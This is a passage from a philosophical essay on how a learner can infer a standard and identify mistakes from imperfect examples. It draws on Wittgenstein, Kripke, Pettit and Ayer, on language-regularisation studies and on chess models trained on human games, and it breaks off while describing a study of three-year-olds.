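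This is too pessimistic about the cases the record can settle. The people in Tenenbaum's experiment expected 32 after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, and expected numbers near 20 after seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20. They had the same biases throughout, so the examples must have made the difference. Limits on the learner produce a list of candidates, and the record can then eliminate many of them. But when the remaining candidates differ only on cases the record does not cover, the learner's bias decides between them, and she will be right only if the standard happens to be of the kind she favours.

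In conventional practices, a learner's tendencies need not fit the standard by luck, since the other participants may share them, as the teachers of Ginsborg's counting child do. A practice may also come to suit its learners' biases as it passes from one generation to the next. Someone with very different biases, such as a native speaker of the language with *blant* and *strant*, could not count on this fit. An apprentice in a craft cannot count on it either, at least where results set the standard, but she can test her guesses.

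Some human standards also have the kind of exception that a sensible learner would ignore. The Gregorian calendar, for example, leaves out the leap day in century years that are not multiples of 400, so that it keeps pace with the seasons. This means that 2100 will not be a leap year. But a list of all the leap years since 1904 includes every fourth year without exception. Someone trying to work out the rule from that list would find "every fourth year" simple and fairly natural, and anyone who suggested that it would fail in 2100 would sound like Kripke's sceptic.

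People know about this exception because somebody wrote it down, and an astronomer who knew what the calendar was for could work out that it needed an adjustment like this. A learner who had only the list could not, so when everyone else went straight from 28 February to 1 March in 2100, she would think they had made a mistake.

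## Whether mistakes can be identified before the standard is known

Like the learner with the list of leap years, anyone who has the wrong standard will mistake some correct performances for slips. A learner might therefore try to identify the slips first and work out the standard from the remaining performances. But a slip is a departure from the standard, so it seems she can't identify slips until she knows the standard.

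The stranger could easily get stuck on the two beginners who castle out of check every evening. If she counts their moves as correct, she will conclude that the rules allow castling out of check, and if she counts them as slips, that the rules forbid it. In both cases, her rule will agree with her judgement of the moves, so the agreement gives her no reason to trust either the rule or the judgement.

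### Meno's question and Aristotle's reply

Plato discusses a similar circle in the *Meno*. Socrates says he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes that he and Meno look for it. At 80d–e, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is. Even if he came across it, how would he know it was what he had been looking for? Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people can't inquire either into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. The stranger could likewise watch a flawless game of chess without being able to tell that it was flawless.

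Socrates replies that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is recollection. He demonstrates this by questioning a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but soon sees that this would give an area of 16. He then tries three feet, sees that this would give an area of nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws the diagonal, and the boy agrees that a square built on it would have an area of eight.

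The boy recognised two of his answers as mistakes before he knew the right one. He understood the question and could work out areas, so he could test each answer. Few philosophers now believe that he was remembering geometry from before he was born. Meno had assumed that people either know a thing or know nothing about it, but the boy was somewhere in between. Similarly, a cook who has never made a good soufflé can tell that a flat one is a failure. But if the stranger guesses that knights move three squares in a straight line, she can't find out that she is wrong by thinking about knights.

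In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle claims that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. In chapter 4, he considers the objection that this is circular, because people who do just acts must already be just, in the same way that people who write correctly must already be literate. He replies that this isn't true even of writing, because a person can produce something grammatical by chance or under someone else's guidance. People have mastered grammar only when they write grammatically from their own knowledge.

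This is a good answer to the objection, because a beginner can perform correctly without knowing the standard. It is less helpful to a beginner who is alone. If he spells ten words at random and happens to get four right, he has no reason to repeat those four rather than the other six. A guide can tell him which to repeat, but only because the guide already knows how to spell. Aristotle notes in chapter 1 that people also become bad builders by building, and that if they didn't, they would not need teachers.

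### Starting from cases or from rules

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm discussed the circle as it applies to knowledge in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973). He asked which things we know, and how we can decide whether we know something. Ancient sceptics argued that nobody can answer either question without first answering the other. Chisholm compared this to sorting good apples from bad ones. To sort them, you need to know the marks of a good apple, but to check whether those marks are right, you need apples you have already sorted.

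Chisholm described two ways to break out of the circle. *Methodists* start with a criterion and accept whatever it implies about particular cases. *Particularists* start with cases they are sure of, such as knowing that they have hands, and look for a criterion that fits them. Chisholm was a particularist, partly because he thought it would be arbitrary to adopt a criterion with no cases to support it. He admitted that particularists beg the question against the sceptic, but he thought any answer would have to beg the question.

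Particularism seems right for someone who has already mastered a practice. English speakers know that "Kicked Mary the boy" is wrong, even if they can't say which rule it breaks. Peter Geach thought Socrates was wrong to demand a definition before accepting any examples, since people know many things without being able to define the terms they use. But English speakers are sure about this sentence because they have learned English. The stranger, who has not learned chess, can at best start from cases that are *probably* correct, such as moves that experienced players make often and nobody objects to.

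Nelson Goodman denied that either the rules or the cases had to come first. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he argued that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other. We change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Goodman acknowledged that this is circular but considered the circle virtuous. John Rawls later applied the idea to justice, and used the name *reflective equilibrium* for the state in which our principles and our judgements about cases agree.

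The stranger could proceed in the same way. Suppose she has decided that a piece captures only by landing on the piece it removes. When she first sees an *en passant* capture, she treats it as a mistake. Then she sees a strong player make the same capture and a strong opponent accept it, so she changes her rule. When she sees the beginners castle out of check, she might keep her rule against it and reject the case, because these two players also make other moves that nobody else makes.

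In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene made a version of this procedure precise for doctors who examine the same patients and disagree, when nobody knows which of them is right. One can start by provisionally accepting the majority's answer for each patient and using these answers to estimate how often each doctor makes mistakes. One then gives more weight to the doctors who seem reliable, works out the answers again, and repeats the process until the answers stop changing. This works well if the doctors make their mistakes independently. If most of them learned the same mistake at medical school, the procedure will give them more weight because they agree, and less weight to the doctor who got it right.

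Philosophers have raised a similar objection to reflective equilibrium. In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that many gamblers believe black is more likely after a long run of red. They may accept this rule on reflection, along with the bets that follow from it, so their rules and judgements are in equilibrium, but they are still wrong about roulette. The stranger could also reach an equilibrium in which the beginners are right to castle out of check and the people who never do it are just cautious. She needs evidence that favours one equilibrium over another.

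### Two hundred moves

Suppose the stranger has watched one kind of piece make 200 moves. Of these, 190 were diagonal and 10 were not. She considers two rules:

- **Strict rule:** the piece may move only diagonally, and players slip 5 per cent of the time.
- **Loose rule:** the piece may move in any direction, and players prefer diagonals 95 per cent of the time.

Both rules give this series of diagonal and other moves a probability of 0.95¹⁹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰, so the series can't favour either rule. More moves won't help if the proportions stay the same, because the two probabilities will still be equal.

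Now suppose she also sees that the players took back 9 of the 10 moves that were not diagonal. Assume that players take back a wrong move 90 per cent of the time and a permitted move 2 per cent of the time, perhaps because they have noticed a better one. The calculation for the ten moves is then:

| | If the strict rule is right | If the loose rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking back each of the nine | 0.9 | 0.02 |
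| Chance of leaving the tenth | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| All ten together | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 | 0.02⁹ × 0.98 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The evidence favours the strict rule by about 8 × 10¹³ to 1. Each move the players took back multiplies the odds by 45, and the one they left divides them by about ten. The players probably took back a few of the 190 diagonal moves as well, but both rules permit those, so they don't affect the comparison.

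The stranger could identify the standard and the mistakes at the same time. She took each rule together with the mistakes it implied and asked which combination made the players' reactions less surprising, so she did not have to know beforehand which moves were mistakes.

She should be much less confident than the figure of 8 × 10¹³ suggests. The calculation assumes she is certain how players treat permitted moves. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that these players take back permitted but unusual moves as often as wrong ones, perhaps out of nervousness. The ten reactions then have a probability of at least 0.01 × 0.039 under the loose rule, and the odds in favour of the strict rule fall to about 100 to 1. The calculation also treats the ten reactions as independent. If one fussy player made all ten moves, his nine retractions might give her little more evidence than the first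 one did.

The tenth move could also be a legal exception rather than a slip that nobody noticed. A third rule might allow both diagonal moves and moves like the tenth one. The reactions are about ten times as likely under this rule as under the strict rule (0.98 against 0.1). The stranger may reasonably think such an exception unlikely to begin with, but the *en passant* capture would look like one the first time she saw it.

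### Whether the circle returns

The stranger used two rates for how often players take back a move, 90 per cent for wrong moves and 2 per cent for permitted ones. One might object that she could have got these rates only by counting, which she could not do without already knowing which moves were wrong.

This is only partly right. She can see that the players took back 9 of the 10 moves that were not diagonal and only a few of the 190 that were, so she knows that they treat the two kinds of move very differently, even if she knows nothing about correctness. But she can't tell from these figures which kind is wrong. Someone could propose the opposite rule, that this piece must *not* move diagonally. Under that rule, the players would be making mistakes 95 per cent of the time, and they would usually be taking back their correct moves and letting their mistakes stand. The rule is absurd, but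 it predicts the same moves and retractions as the strict rule, with the same probabilities.

The stranger can exclude it only by assuming that people usually manage to follow the rules of their own games, and that they are more likely to take back a mistake than a correct move. She could have learned both of these assumptions about people before she saw this game. As with Wittgenstein's example of a slip of the tongue, she can tell that people who wince and start again are probably correcting themselves without knowing how the piece moves.

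Taking back a move can have rules of its own, though. In tournament chess, a legal move has to stand, however bad it is, so a move that has to be replaced was probably illegal. In a friendly game, a player may take back a move simply because it was bad. The stranger will misread retractions if she doesn't know which custom the players follow, and that custom is part of what she is trying to learn.

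The observer can also treat her beliefs about corrections as provisional. If she notices that players often take back diagonal moves just after seeing they will lose a piece, she can infer that this group lets people undo bad moves, and give such retractions less weight as evidence of the rules. Some computer scientists have tried to build learning systems that also treat feedback as uncertain at every level.

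Children do learn a first practice, so they must be able to respond to some reactions without first learning a standard for reading them. A baby doesn't need to know any rules to be upset by a shout or encouraged by a smile. This avoids a regress like the one Wittgenstein found in interpretations, in which each standard for reading reactions would require another. The argument doesn't explain how the ability works or show that children always interpret reactions correctly. It does show that a learner who already has suitable tendencies may be able to identify some mistakes before knowing the standard. A learner who had no tendency to treat any reaction as a correction would learn nothing from seeing moves taken back.

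### A child who signed more consistently than his parents

Some learners do better than the people they learn from, even when those people are poorly able to correct them. In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) studied a deaf boy they called Simon, who learned American Sign Language from his deaf parents. His parents had started learning it after age 15 and, like many late learners, were inconsistent in using its *morphemes*, the meaningful parts that make up signs and words. Simon saw no other signing he could have learned the language from.

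Singleton and Newport tested Simon when he was seven, and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers. He used the morphemes much more consistently than his parents did, and on most of them he did as well as the eight children. The exception was classifiers, a complicated group of morphemes that even children of native signers learn late. Simon used these more consistently than his parents did, but he did not fully regularise them.

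Chen and Schuler (2022) explain that Simon surpassed his parents by using their most frequent forms even more often than they did. If his parents used the right form more often than any particular wrong one, Simon could have acquired the right form by always using the most common one. He would not have needed to know that any of their signs were mistakes.

Simon is only one child, and nobody controlled what he saw. In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) therefore taught people invented languages. In their first experiment, 40 adults watched filmed scenes and heard sentences describing them, over six sessions of almost half an hour each. They then completed new sentences. The languages were regular except for their *determiners*, small words like "the", which came after the noun. Some participants heard a determiner after every noun. Others heard one after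 45, 60 or 75 per cent of the nouns, and nothing in the sentence predicted when it would appear.

The adults mostly reproduced the inconsistency they heard. Of the 27 who heard inconsistent determiners and learned enough words to complete the sentences, 23 used determiners inconsistently themselves. In Simon's position, these adults would presumably have signed much as his parents did.

For the second experiment, Hudson Kam and Newport invented a simpler language of 17 words, which they called Sillyspeak. They taught it to eight adults and to children aged five to seven, 15 of whom learned enough to take the tests. Some participants heard the determiner after every noun in a sentence, and others heard it after 60 per cent of them. The groups were very small, so it is clearest to give the number of people who used the determiner in each way:

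| | Always | Never | In some other regular pattern | Inconsistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children who heard it every time | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Children who heard it 60% of the time | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adults who heard it every time | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adults who heard it 60% of the time | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Five of the seven children who heard the determiner inconsistently made the language regular. Four of these five did so by leaving the determiner out, although most nouns in the sentences they heard had one. They may still have been following the majority, because the experimenters had also taught them the nouns separately, without determiners. Including those lessons, only 35 per cent of the nouns they heard had a determiner.

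Three of the children who heard the determiner every time are harder to explain this way. Two never used it. The third used it in sentences like "the bear hits the cup" but not in sentences like "the bear falls", despite hearing it in both. A tendency to regularise can therefore produce consistent mistakes even in a child who has heard only correct examples.

With so few participants, the difference between children and adults in this experiment was not statistically significant. It became significant when Hudson Kam and Newport compared the children with the adults from the first experiment, but those adults had learned a larger language, and from videotapes. *Examining Impoverished Input* uses Simon's case to propose that children, but not adults, can turn inconsistent examples into a formal grammar. However, adults don't always reproduce inconsistency. In *Getting it right by getting it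 wrong*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) found that adults regularised more when one determiner was common and the other examples were split among several rival forms.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

How well a learner does depends greatly on whether people's errors are scattered. Suppose a chess position has one good move and six bad ones, and players find the good move in only 400 of 1,000 games. If they choose each bad move about 100 times, the good move is still the most common, and a learner who copies the most common move will do better than the players. But if everyone who misses the good move plays the same bad one, that move occurs 600 times and the learner will copy it. Watching more games will only make her more confident that it is correct.

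Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a computer can outplay the people it imitates. They trained three language models on chess games from the website Lichess, which hosted about a billion games in the months they used. They limited the players' ratings to 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models learned to predict the next character in each game's written record. The records included who won, but the models weren't given the rules or the players' ratings.

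A model like this gives a probability to each possible continuation. If it chooses moves at random according to these probabilities, it will blunder about as often as the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a perfect imitator that chooses this way can't do better than the best player it imitates, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The result changes at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes the model almost always choose the most probable continuation. This works like a majority vote among the players. At the lowest temperature, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

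The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a crucial moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of these blunders.

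The third model did no better than the 1500-rated players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the stronger players' moves were less varied. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. In common positions, the players' choices did become less varied as the maximum rating rose. However, this measurement left out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. A literal vote is impossible when only one player has faced a position, so the models must also have generalised from similar ones.

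The experiment shows that a learner can discard mistakes without first identifying them. It is weaker evidence about learning the rules of chess, because Lichess doesn't allow illegal moves, so the records contained none. Even the improvement in strength could be detected only with another way of judging play, and Zhang and colleagues measured it by playing the models against Stockfish, a strong chess program. They describe the effect as "just denoising of errors", and say they found no evidence that their models could produce solutions that a human expert could not.

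A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used an invented world of fictional people and places so that the researchers could control who was wrong about what. They trained a small language model on statements about this world written by simulated experts. In one experiment, each expert believed only 20 per cent of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief in place of each of the others. When 100 such experts supplied the training data, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. At a higher temperature, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

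Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, but argue that a learner can still succeed if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. A lawyer, for example, is more likely than a cryptographer to comment on a point of law. In their simulations, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent or 10 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. The model didn't need to identify the experts, because the people who would have misled it said little. The stranger can't rely on this at a chess club where the two beginners castle out of check every evening.

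If everyone makes the same mistake and nobody keeps quiet, counting performances can't reveal it. The evidence has to come from elsewhere. The villagers who all forget to carry, for example, could find their mistake by counting their fruit. Abreu and colleagues tested whether a somewhat larger model could reach new answers by combining what different experts knew. Each question required two facts, such as who someone's employer was and where that employer was born, and no single expert knew both. The model got 34 per cent of these questions right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy, and more than 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. A learner can therefore sometimes reach an answer that nobody gave her, although in this experiment the experts had supplied each of the facts needed.

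Another recent experiment shows that a model can imitate bad play while still representing what makes it bad. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts how a player with a given rating will move, including the player's mistakes. They chose over a million positions in which it blundered when set to the lowest rating but found the best move when set to a high one. They could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal states with about 96 per cent accuracy, whatever the rating. When they retrained only the model's final layer, it found the best move at the lowest ratings 82.8 per cent of the time, up from 14.4 per cent.

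The model therefore contained the information needed for good moves while it was playing badly. But Maia-2's training data included the players' ratings, which indicated who usually won, and Jiao and colleagues used the best moves as the correct answers when they retrained the final layer. A learner who had only a record of the moves played would have neither. She might notice that people play in several styles, and even learn to imitate each one, without being able to tell which was best.

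### Whether regularising a pattern finds what is correct

Simon made his parents' signing more regular, and the result closely resembled the signing of children who had learned from native signers. Those children provide independent evidence that he got it right. The children who learned Sillyspeak also made it more regular, but Sillyspeak had no native speakers to compare them with.

It is unclear what the right answer was for the children who heard the determiner 60 per cent of the time. Perhaps Sillyspeak requires a determiner after every noun, and its speakers leave it out by mistake 40 per cent of the time. Or perhaps the determiner is optional, and they like to use it 60 per cent of the time. As with the diagonal moves, the sentences fit both rules equally well. The one child who always used the determiner was right if it is required. If it is optional, the adults who used it only sometimes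 were more faithful to the language than the children who made it regular. If speakers of Sillyspeak had winced when they left the determiner out, the participants would have had a reason to think it was required.

An observer who recorded only what the children said would also have misjudged what sounded right to them. Hudson Kam and Newport asked the children to rate sentences by pointing to happy or sad faces, scored from 1 to 4. Most of the children who had heard the determiner inconsistently never used it themselves, yet as a group they gave an average of 3.54 to sentences that included it in the right place and 2.52 to sentences that left it out. They rated sentences without it about as low as sentences with it in the wrong place, which they had never heard. The adults who had heard it inconsistently gave sentences without it 3.06 and sentences with it in the wrong place 1.50.

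Some variation is also part of the standard, so a learner who removed it would be making a mistake. English speakers say both "walking" and "walkin'", depending on who they are talking to and the occasion. Someone who noticed that "walking" was more common and used it everywhere would sound stiff among friends. Chen and Schuler point out that children do not always regularise variation in language. If children always did, they would have trouble learning patterns like this one.

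In a conventional practice, regularising can also create a standard where there wasn't one. According to Hudson Kam and Newport, this may have happened when new languages emerged among people who had no native language in common. The adults spoke these languages inconsistently, and the children who learned from them may have made the languages more regular. Something similar happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, which emerged among deaf people who had no effective contact with the languages around them. The younger children saw older signers use certain grammatical devices inconsistently, and developed those devices further. Since no earlier community had used the resulting grammar, the children can't have recovered it from their elders' mistakes. But once they all signed in the new way, a newcomer who signed like the older generation might be making a mistake.

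Simon's case was different because a community of native signers already existed, although he had not learned from them. His parents had learned the language late and imperfectly, but from people who used it, and their most frequent signs retained enough of its grammar for him to recover most of it. If both parents had consistently used the same wrong form, he would probably have learned that form perfectly.

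## What teaching and memory contribute, and whether a solitary agent can do without them

Simon had two parents to copy, and they had learned to sign from other people. Suppose instead that someone has nobody to copy and nobody to correct her. She can still do something repeatedly, remember how she did it before and try to do it the same way again. It is not obvious that she could make a mistake, or that she could find out she had made one.

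### The private diarist

In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a man who keeps a diary about a certain sensation, writing "S" in a calendar on every day he has it. Nobody else can know about the sensation, and he can't define "S" in other words. So when he first writes the sign, he concentrates on the sensation to impress on himself the connection between the two.

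In Wittgenstein's example, the diarist's ceremony is supposed to ensure that he will remember the connection between the sign S and his sensation correctly. But when a sensation next week strikes him as S again, he has only that impression to go on. Whatever seems right to him will be right, which for Wittgenstein means that we can't talk about "right" here at all. A man who records his headaches may have other evidence to check his diary against. His wife may notice him rubbing his temples on a day he left blank, or he may find that he has used up the aspirin.

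In section 265, Wittgenstein argues that the diarist could check his entry by recalling what S felt like the first time only if something could show whether that memory was accurate. He compares the diarist to a traveller who isn't sure when his train leaves and pictures the page of the timetable. The picture can help the traveller because it may be accurate and he could compare it with the printed page. If nothing could show whether it was accurate, consulting it would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true, since copies from the same press contain the same mistakes.

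Anthony Kenny thought that Wittgenstein's diarist never gave "S" a meaning that he could later remember or forget. For Kenny, this problem came before the one some readers find in Wittgenstein, that the diarist can't trust his memory. Suppose the first sensation was a dull ache in his left side before lunch. Even if he remembered it perfectly, he would not know whether a sharp ache in the same place was S, because concentrating on the first ache did not settle which of its features mattered. Kripke's sceptic allowed Jones a perfect memory of her sums, and that did not help her either.

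### Memory as evidence and memory as the standard

A memory can be evidence of a standard without being the standard itself. If a retired organist tries to recall how many verses her church used to sing at Easter, the right answer depends on what the church did, so an old service sheet could prove her memory wrong. The diarist also relies on memory to judge whether today's sensation is S, but nothing apart from his impression that it is the same determines whether he is right.

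People often overrule their memories. Wittgenstein's example, in section 56, is a colour that appears whenever two particular chemicals combine. If it looked brighter today than yesterday, we might decide that we had misremembered yesterday's colour, since the same chemicals should produce the same result. He concludes that we do not always treat memory as the highest court of appeal. Sometimes we trust memory instead, and say that a colour sample has faded because it no longer matches what we remember.

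A solitary person can have checks like these. A woman who lives alone and dyes wool with lichen can keep a strand from each batch. If today's wool looks redder than last year's strand, she has reason to doubt her recipe, her memory or the strand, and she can look into each. She might find that the strand had faded from hanging in a sunny window.

In section 270, Wittgenstein gives even the diarist a check of this sort. The diarist finds that whenever he has the sensation, an instrument shows a rise in his blood pressure. He can then use the sensation to predict a rise and check the instrument to see whether he was wrong. Wittgenstein adds that it no longer seems to matter whether he has recognised the sensation correctly, as long as his blood pressure goes up. The diarist has learned to judge his blood pressure by a standard, though perhaps not the one he set out to establish.

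Every method for finding a standard also depends on memory. A learner needs to keep earlier performances available, in her head or on paper, before she can start. The stranger watching chess could not notice that pawns usually capture diagonally if she forgot each capture as soon as she saw it. But even a perfect memory would give her only a record of what people did.

### Crusoe on his island

In *Can There Be a Private Language?* (1954), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that a solitary person could invent a language. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe left on an island as an infant, before he could speak, and raised by a wolf. This Crusoe learns to recognise many of the island's plants and animals, and Ayer saw no reason why he could not also invent names for them. Crusoe may sometimes misapply a name, for example by mistaking a bird flying past for a kind he has already named, when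 a closer look would have shown him that it was different.

Ayer also criticised the argument about the timetable. Even if the traveller fetches the printed page, he still has to recognise the figures on it. If he distrusts his eyes, he can ask a clerk, but then he has to recognise the clerk's words. Every check ends with somebody recognising something without a further check, and Ayer thought that if this is acceptable for the traveller, it should be acceptable for the diarist.

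Ayer is right that checking has to stop somewhere, but the traveller could check further if he had a reason to, by asking a second clerk or going to the station to see when the train leaves. The diarist has no further way to check his first impression. Ayer's argument is therefore more convincing about the names of birds than about the diarist's "S", because Crusoe can follow the bird to its nest, keep a feather, or notice that it eats fish when birds of the other kind eat seeds.

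Kripke did not think that his Wittgenstein rules out Ayer's Crusoe, although many people assume so because correctness is supposed to depend on a community. He said that if we describe Crusoe as following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him. He denied that someone *considered* in isolation can follow a rule, whether or not the person lives alone. We could watch Crusoe through a telescope, see that he counts his coconuts as we would and say that he means plus, even if he did not know that we existed.

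This explains how we can be entitled to describe Crusoe's mistakes, but it doesn't help him find them. Simon Blackburn's defence of the solitary rule-follower in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) comes closer. He argued that an individual at different times is much like a community at one time. If members of a community can treat each other's answers as open to correction, Crusoe should be able to treat his own answers from other days the same way.

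Suppose Crusoe uses "gub" for a kind of edible berry. One evening he calls a berry gub, and the next morning he says it isn't. He could put a single conflict like this down to a change of mood. But if he notices that his evening answers often conflict with his morning ones, and that his morning answers agree with each other, he has a reason to blame the poor light. He can then doubt an evening judgement before he checks it. Comparing his answers would not reveal a mistake he made consistently, such as misjudging the ripeness of berries because he is colour-blind.

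### Disagreement as a sign of error

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit made this attitude to disagreement part of his account of rule-following. In *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990), he accepted that a few examples fit countless rules, but argued that they can exemplify one rule *for a particular person* because they incline her to continue in one way. Her inclination can still lead her to break the rule, since something may be interfering with her. If her answer conflicts with someone else's, or with her own at another time, she assumes that something has gone wrong on one side and looks for it. The correct answer is the one she would be inclined to give without such interference.

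Like Warren, Pettit relies on the idea of conditions without interference, but he doesn't try to list them in advance. People discover what counts as interference by trying to explain their disagreements, as Crusoe discovered that dusk was a bad time to judge berries.

Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, gives other people a larger role. He asks how "humanoids", creatures like us except that they don't yet follow rules, might come to follow them. He is particularly interested in *basic* rules, which a person follows without having a definition to consult, such as the rule for calling something a game.

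The humanoids can already become *sensitised* to a pattern, as a pigeon does when it learns to peck at triangular doors for food. The pigeon responds correctly to new doors of different sizes and colours. According to Pettit, the pigeon can believe of each door that it is triangular, but it can't think about triangularity, so it can't try to judge correctly which things are triangular.

The humanoids also act together. Even children between one and three will build a tower with someone and protest if their partner stops adding blocks. To plan a hunt, the humanoids need to think about the kind of animal they are after and assume that their partners have the same kind in mind. They may then invent a name for it, such as Pettit's "tigroo".

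This is still not enough for following a rule. If one humanoid calls an animal a tigroo and another disagrees, they may just give up the hunt. Each of them might be using "tigroo" for whatever strikes him as one. Pettit calls this a *solipsistic* rule, and in *Pettit's Wittgenstein* he describes it as a game of spot-the-tigroo that each humanoid plays alone and cannot lose. He doesn't think it is really a rule, because the disposition that makes a humanoid say "tigroo" also determines that he is right to say it.

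Teaching changes how the humanoids respond to disagreement. Someone who teaches a child to recognise tigroos has to assume that there is one pattern and that both of them can recognise it. When two competent people disagree, they therefore assume that one of them had a poor view of the animal or that something distorted his perception of it, since they can't conclude that they mean different things. If they can't tell which of them it was, they can ask others. Pettit thinks the majority's answer is bound to be right on matters of convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box. On a question such as an object's exact colour, it is only more likely to be right, since one person is more likely to be colour-blind than to be the only one who can see the colour properly.

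A humanoid who gives way to the majority does so because he takes the others' answers as evidence about the animal, not because he wants to fit in. Pettit can therefore allow that all of them may be wrong. He cites a suggestion that people have become more sensitive to violet as they evolved. This would explain why painters made little use of violet before the 1860s, and it would mean that whole generations failed to see a colour that was there.

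Pettit admits in a footnote that a solitary humanoid might conceivably notice that his responses vary, identify what interferes with them and try to track what shows up when nothing interferes. He cites Blackburn as defending this possibility. But Pettit claims that we could not expect this to happen reliably, whereas creatures who teach each other would be almost bound to start following rules.

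One of Pettit's examples suggests that he may underestimate the solitary humanoid. Someone who habitually mistakes peppers for tomatoes will realise that something is wrong when he bites into one, even if nobody disagrees with him. A humanoid who hunted alone would have similar experiences whenever a supposed tigroo turned out to have the wrong tracks or taste, and it is hard to believe that he would never learn to doubt his first impression. Other people seem more important when no such experience would reveal a mistake, as when judging whether a telephone booth is a box.

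Pettit mentions Alexander Miller's charge that the account may be circular, because the humanoids might already need to follow rules to do what is supposed to explain rule-following. Pettit replies that they need only be disposed to act as though there were a common pattern, by balking when they disagree and looking for an obstacle. They need not think about such a pattern or draw conclusions about one. This answers the charge if creatures who don't follow rules can balk at a disagreement. A sceptic would say that they can balk at a *difference*, but that seeing it as a disagreement means taking both sides to be answering the same question.

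### A ritual with a forgotten step

Most solitary practitioners have not been alone all their lives. Suppose an old woman is the last person who knows the ceremony her village used to perform at the start of the fishing season. She learned it as a girl from people who are now dead. It has twelve steps, and she has forgotten the seventh.

The villagers' earlier practice determines what the seventh step of the ceremony is, and her memory is one source of evidence about it. She thinks she has forgotten the step, and she would accept that a letter describing the ceremony could show her what it was. If the standard consisted in what she remembers, she could not have forgotten a step. The ceremony would have eleven steps, or the seventh would be whatever she decided it was.

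Physical traces can also confirm or contradict her memory because, unlike a second copy of the newspaper, they come from a separate source. Suppose the doorstep of the old meeting house has a scorched hollow in it, and a photograph from her childhood shows a girl kneeling there with a bowl. These establish that somebody burned things on the doorstep and that a girl once knelt there, but not that either act was part of the ceremony. Even if the photograph shows the seventh step of the ceremony, the girl may have been doing it wrong.

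The old woman can also consider how the steps fit together. At the end of the sixth, an unlit lamp stands on the windowsill, and at the start of the eighth, someone carries it, burning, to the boats, so somebody must have lit it during the seventh. This is strong evidence of what the seventh step achieved, but it doesn't show who lit the lamp, what they lit it from or what they said. She might reasonably guess that they spoke the blessing three times, because they did so in every other step, though a ceremony may have exceptions, as chess and the calendar do.

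The ceremony's purpose leaves more than one possibility open. If the ceremony was for the safety of the boats, lighting the lamp from the hearth, which stands for home, would suit it as well as lighting it from a candle in the church. Purpose would be more useful if the step had a practical function, such as drying out the wick.

Finally, she may recognise the step when she tries it, even though she can't recall it. Suppose she thinks of ten ways to light the lamp, all equally likely. The right one would feel familiar to her with a probability of 80 per cent, and each wrong one with a probability of 10 per cent. If she tries one at random and it feels familiar, the probability that it is right is

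(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

If she already knew from the photograph that seven of the ten were impossible, and tried one of the other three, the same feeling would raise the probability to 80 per cent. The feeling adds to the evidence from the photograph because the two are independent.

This evidence can become less reliable as she uses it. After she has practised one version for a week, it will feel familiar whether or not the villagers ever performed it, so she can't use that feeling to confirm that they did.

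Reconstruction becomes invention when the evidence leaves several versions open and she picks one for some other reason, perhaps because it is the most beautiful. This is fine as long as she doesn't claim to have remembered it. If she teaches her version to the village children and they perform it for years, a child who leaves out the step will be making a mistake by the standard of the revived ceremony. The same is true of people who play Tablut today by the four-man rule. But the children's acceptance of the step can't make it true that the fishermen performed it a century ago. There may never have been anything to recover, because the fishermen may have lit the lamp from whatever was burning.

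### Children who infer a norm from one act

The old woman's teachers presumably told her when she got a step wrong. Children also infer standards that nobody has taught them, sometimes where no standard exists. In the first experiment in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), 48 three-year-olds in Germany saw an adult take some objects out of her bag and do something arbitrary that she seemed to have just made up, such as pushing one forward with the flat end of a piece of wood. A hand puppet, which had been asleep, then got a similar result by laying the wood on top of the object and pushing. The children had a chance to object if they thought the puppet was doing it wrong.

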